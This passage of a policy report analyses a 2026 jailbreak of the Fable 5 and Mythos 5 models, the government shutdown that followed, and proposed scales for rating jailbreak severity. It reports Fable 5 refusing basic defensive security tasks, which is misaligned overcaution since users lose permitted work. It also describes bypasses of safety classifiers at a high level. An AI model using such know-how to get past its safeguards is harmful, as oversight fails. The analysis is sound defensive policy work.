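The government was worried about what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Sacks argued that a bypass allowing people to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. An official told Axios that other models posed less of a threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Safeguards that fail on an easy request might also fail on a dangerous one, and the government could reasonably want to act before someone demonstrated that.

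But a classifier's mistake on a borderline request is weak evidence of how it handles a plainly dangerous one. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and nobody has published evidence that it did. The government may have known more. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

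Officials' view of the company also affected the decision. One source told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it. In Axios' later report *They screwed us* (2026), officials claimed Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cyber security. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied any connection.

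Anthropic objected most strongly to the standard the government had applied. It said that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, the release of new models would essentially stop. That is probably right if any jailbreak is enough to trigger a recall, since AISI's red team has found universal ones in nearly every system it has tested. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thought restrictions on AI exports might sometimes be justified, also criticised the lack of clear rules.

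### The safety margin

Amazon's researchers could bypass a safeguard without reaching anything very dangerous because Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. The company calls these blocked requests a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, everything that should score above 0.7 is dangerous, and a jailbreak disguises requests so that their scores fall by 0.3. If the company blocks only requests that score above 0.7, a dangerous request that should score 0.9 will score 0.6 and get through. If the company blocks everything above 0.4, the classifier will still stop that request, but a much less dangerous one, such as a request to find a simple bug, will score 0.2 instead of 0.5 and get through. These numbers are invented, and a real jailbreak would not lower every score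 by the same amount.

In this example, the extra protection means that honest users whose requests score between 0.4 and 0.7 get answers from the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. Those answers may be good enough for everyday work, but they defeat the purpose of paying for a stronger model. CyberScoop reported that Fable 5's refusals of basic defensive tasks became a joke among security workers the day the model was released.

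In July, Anthropic published more detail about what it meant to block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a margin |
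| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained seems to belong in the low-risk row, as Anthropic said. The exploit demonstration is harder to place because exploit development is in the high-risk row. The classifier may therefore have missed something Anthropic wanted it to block, even though the result was useless to an attacker with access to any other model. Moussouris would presumably call the same code a test of a repair. A classifier cannot easily distinguish the two, because the difference depends on what the user does next.

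To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocked that technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to remove this ability would make the model worse for defenders, and the extra false positives partly support her warning. The day after Anthropic restored Fable 5, she published a follow-up arguing that it was still slowing defenders down.

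The Commerce Department allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, the department's testing centre, CAISI, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Under the looser rules that Anthropic adopted for Fable 5.1 in September, much of what had led to the shutdown would no longer have required a jailbreak.

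### Four meanings of "universal"

On 12 June, Anthropic called the bypass "narrow" and "non-universal", and said no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. How reassuring this is depends on the definition of "universal", which varies even within Anthropic.

Suppose someone finds a piece of text that makes a model answer nine out of ten new questions about hacking. It fails on the tenth, and it cannot get the model through a long attack as an agent. Under the definitions in use, the same finding may or may not count:

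| Where the definition comes from | What a universal jailbreak must do | Does the example count? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's February work | Work on a range of questions not used to build it | Yes |
| Anthropic's bug bounty | Work on all the target questions | No, it fails on one |
| Fable 5's system card | Work on most or all cyber tasks | Probably not, if the tasks include long attacks |
| CNAS | Work on many different requests, perhaps in unrelated domains | Yes, unless it has to work in other domains too |

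The bounty's questions concern biological and chemical weapons, so the table applies its rule to a different subject. CNAS's example is "Do Anything Now", an early ChatGPT jailbreak that users could add to almost any request, whether about hacking, weapons or sexual content. BPJ has not been shown to work that widely, since AISI tested the companies' systems only on biological misuse.

AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 resembles the example because it worked on single questions but not reliably on long agent tasks. AISI's Xander Davies described it as "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, so AISI was not yet counting it as one. If AISI had been testing a system that only answered questions, the same success might have counted as a universal jailbreak.

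The definition of a universal jailbreak affects how safe a model appears. With a stricter definition, a company can truthfully say for longer that nobody has found one. A looser definition could make a model sound defenceless when an attacker still cannot use it for a complete attack. Anthropic and AISI may each have good reasons for their definitions, but their counts of universal jailbreaks are comparable only if the definitions match.

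Companies and outsiders disagree on what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5's release, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it and posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. AISI's usual definition counts any help that a model's safeguards should block, even if that help is of little use.

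Universality measures only how widely a jailbreak works. A narrow jailbreak that produced one working attack on hospital software could be far more dangerous than a universal jailbreak of a weak model that could provide only textbook information.

### Two ways to measure severity

After the shutdown, both Anthropic and CNAS proposed judging jailbreaks on several criteria. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, covers only hacking. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

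A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

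If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops there and gives the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the reviewer adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The final level can be higher than this but not lower. The reviewer might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software or if the company has no quick way to fix it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before anyone else knew about it, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same finding today would give an attacker zero gain, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker could use one instead.

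By this method, Amazon's bypass would apparently be rated CJS-0, since Anthropic found that weaker models could produce all the same results. But that rating would reflect only what the researchers asked for. Someone who tests a jailbreak on easy bugs, perhaps to avoid creating a dangerous exploit, will find no capability gain even if the jailbreak would also work on harder ones. The reviewer would need to try the technique on more dangerous tasks before accepting the rating.

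Adding the scores can also rank a severe but narrow jailbreak far below a broad one that adds little. Suppose each of the four criteria is scored from 0 to 4. A secret technique that gives experts a severe new capability, but works on one target and takes great skill to use, would score 4 out of 16. A public, easy and very broad technique that barely improves on existing tools would score 13. The second may well cause more trouble overall, but a government worried about a single attack on the power grid would care more about the first. Anthropic's option to raise the final level helps, but it leaves the most important cases to judgement.

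CNAS proposes four axes for judging jailbreaks on any subject. Universality is how many requests and domains the jailbreak works on. Depth is whether it works for one question, a longer conversation or a long agentic task. Unlocks refers to how dangerous the resulting material or behaviour is. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

| What the reviewer wants to know | Anthropic's scale | CNAS's axes |
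|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How widely does it work? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it last through a long task? | No separate criterion | Depth |
| How much work does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition, as AISI's partial success against Fable 5 suggests. Anthropic's scale captures some of it indirectly, because a jailbreak that keeps failing takes more effort to use and gives an attacker less. However, CNAS gives no numerical scores or cut-offs, so two reviewers could agree on every axis and still disagree about whether to take a model offline.

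CNAS is more specific about who should judge severity. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. The agencies would reproduce each attack and its variants, test the attack on other companies' models, judge its severity, share the findings within government and decide when to allow publication. Depending on the risk, the response could be a patch, identity checks for users or, in the worst cases, an end to public access. The agencies would also meet AI companies every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

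Testing other companies' models is probably the most valuable part of this proposal. In June, it would have let the government check Anthropic's central claim within days, before or instead of imposing controls. Giving security agencies the power to authorise publication is more debatable. Researchers already complain about companies' non-disclosure agreements, and an intelligence agency may have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret.

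### Rating the February finding

AISI's February result shows how much information such a rating needs. CNAS did not apply its axes to BPJ. The ratings here are illustrative, come from neither CNAS nor AISI, and describe the finding as it stood when AISI published it.

| Axis | Illustrative rating | Reason | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | Many requests in one domain | The texts worked on new questions about biological misuse | Whether they would work on chemical, nuclear or cyber questions |
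| Depth | Single questions, and probably short conversations | Further prompting raised the average score on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% | Whether they would work throughout a long agent task |
| Unlocks | Potentially severe | The answers contained much of the technical detail the graders looked for | Whether a novice could use them, and whether other models or public sources offer the same help |
| Diffusion | Low | AISI withheld the working texts and part of the method | Whether anyone outside AISI and the two companies has a working version |

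The rating for unlocks matters most and is the least certain. A rubric score does not show how much closer an answer brings someone to a weapon. Measuring that would require biologists to judge the answers and compare them with what an attacker could get from an unguarded open-weight model. AISI may have done this privately, and there are good reasons not to publish the details.

If one of BPJ's finished texts leaked, its diffusion rating could rise from low to high overnight and stay there until the company blocked the text, but few people would still have the method itself. A reviewer should therefore rate the method and the finished text separately, which neither proposal explicitly requires.

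On the same axes, Amazon's bypass looks less serious than BPJ in almost every way. It applied to a narrow kind of request and gave access to help that weaker models already offered. Only its diffusion was clearly higher, because it took little skill and news reports soon described it. Yet it led to the first use of export controls to withdraw a widely used commercial AI model, while BPJ led to no such order. This was partly because Mythos 5 was much more powerful than the models AISI had attacked, and partly because AISI had worked quietly with both companies for weeks, whereas officials received Amazon's report at the same time as, or before, a shared assessment of its severity.

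### Adoption by December 2026

Anthropic made several commitments to the US government to regain access for its users. It would give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Finally, it promised to monitor its main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock.

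The administration had meanwhile taken a larger role in model releases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An official had told Axios in June that future models as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration first. Companies could not tell from any of this how severe a jailbreak would have to be before the government acted.

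The White House also launched a clearinghouse in July to validate reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Anthropic had promised to take part. Moussouris questioned whether the clearinghouse would fix the problems that recent incidents had exposed. It deals with flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, so it is not the process for assessing jailbreaks that CNAS had recommended.

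Industry made more progress on a common scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compared Anthropic's idea with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had proposed a CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's criteria. If developers adopted it, a company would find it harder to choose whichever definition suited its latest result.

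*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have the government set the standard instead. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI models within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify the safeguards for each level. The levels would resemble those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. They would apply to models rather than jailbreaks, but they could provide an official judgement of how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed, which both severity scales lack. By early December, there was no public sign that the US government had adopted either these levels or an official scale for jailbreaks.
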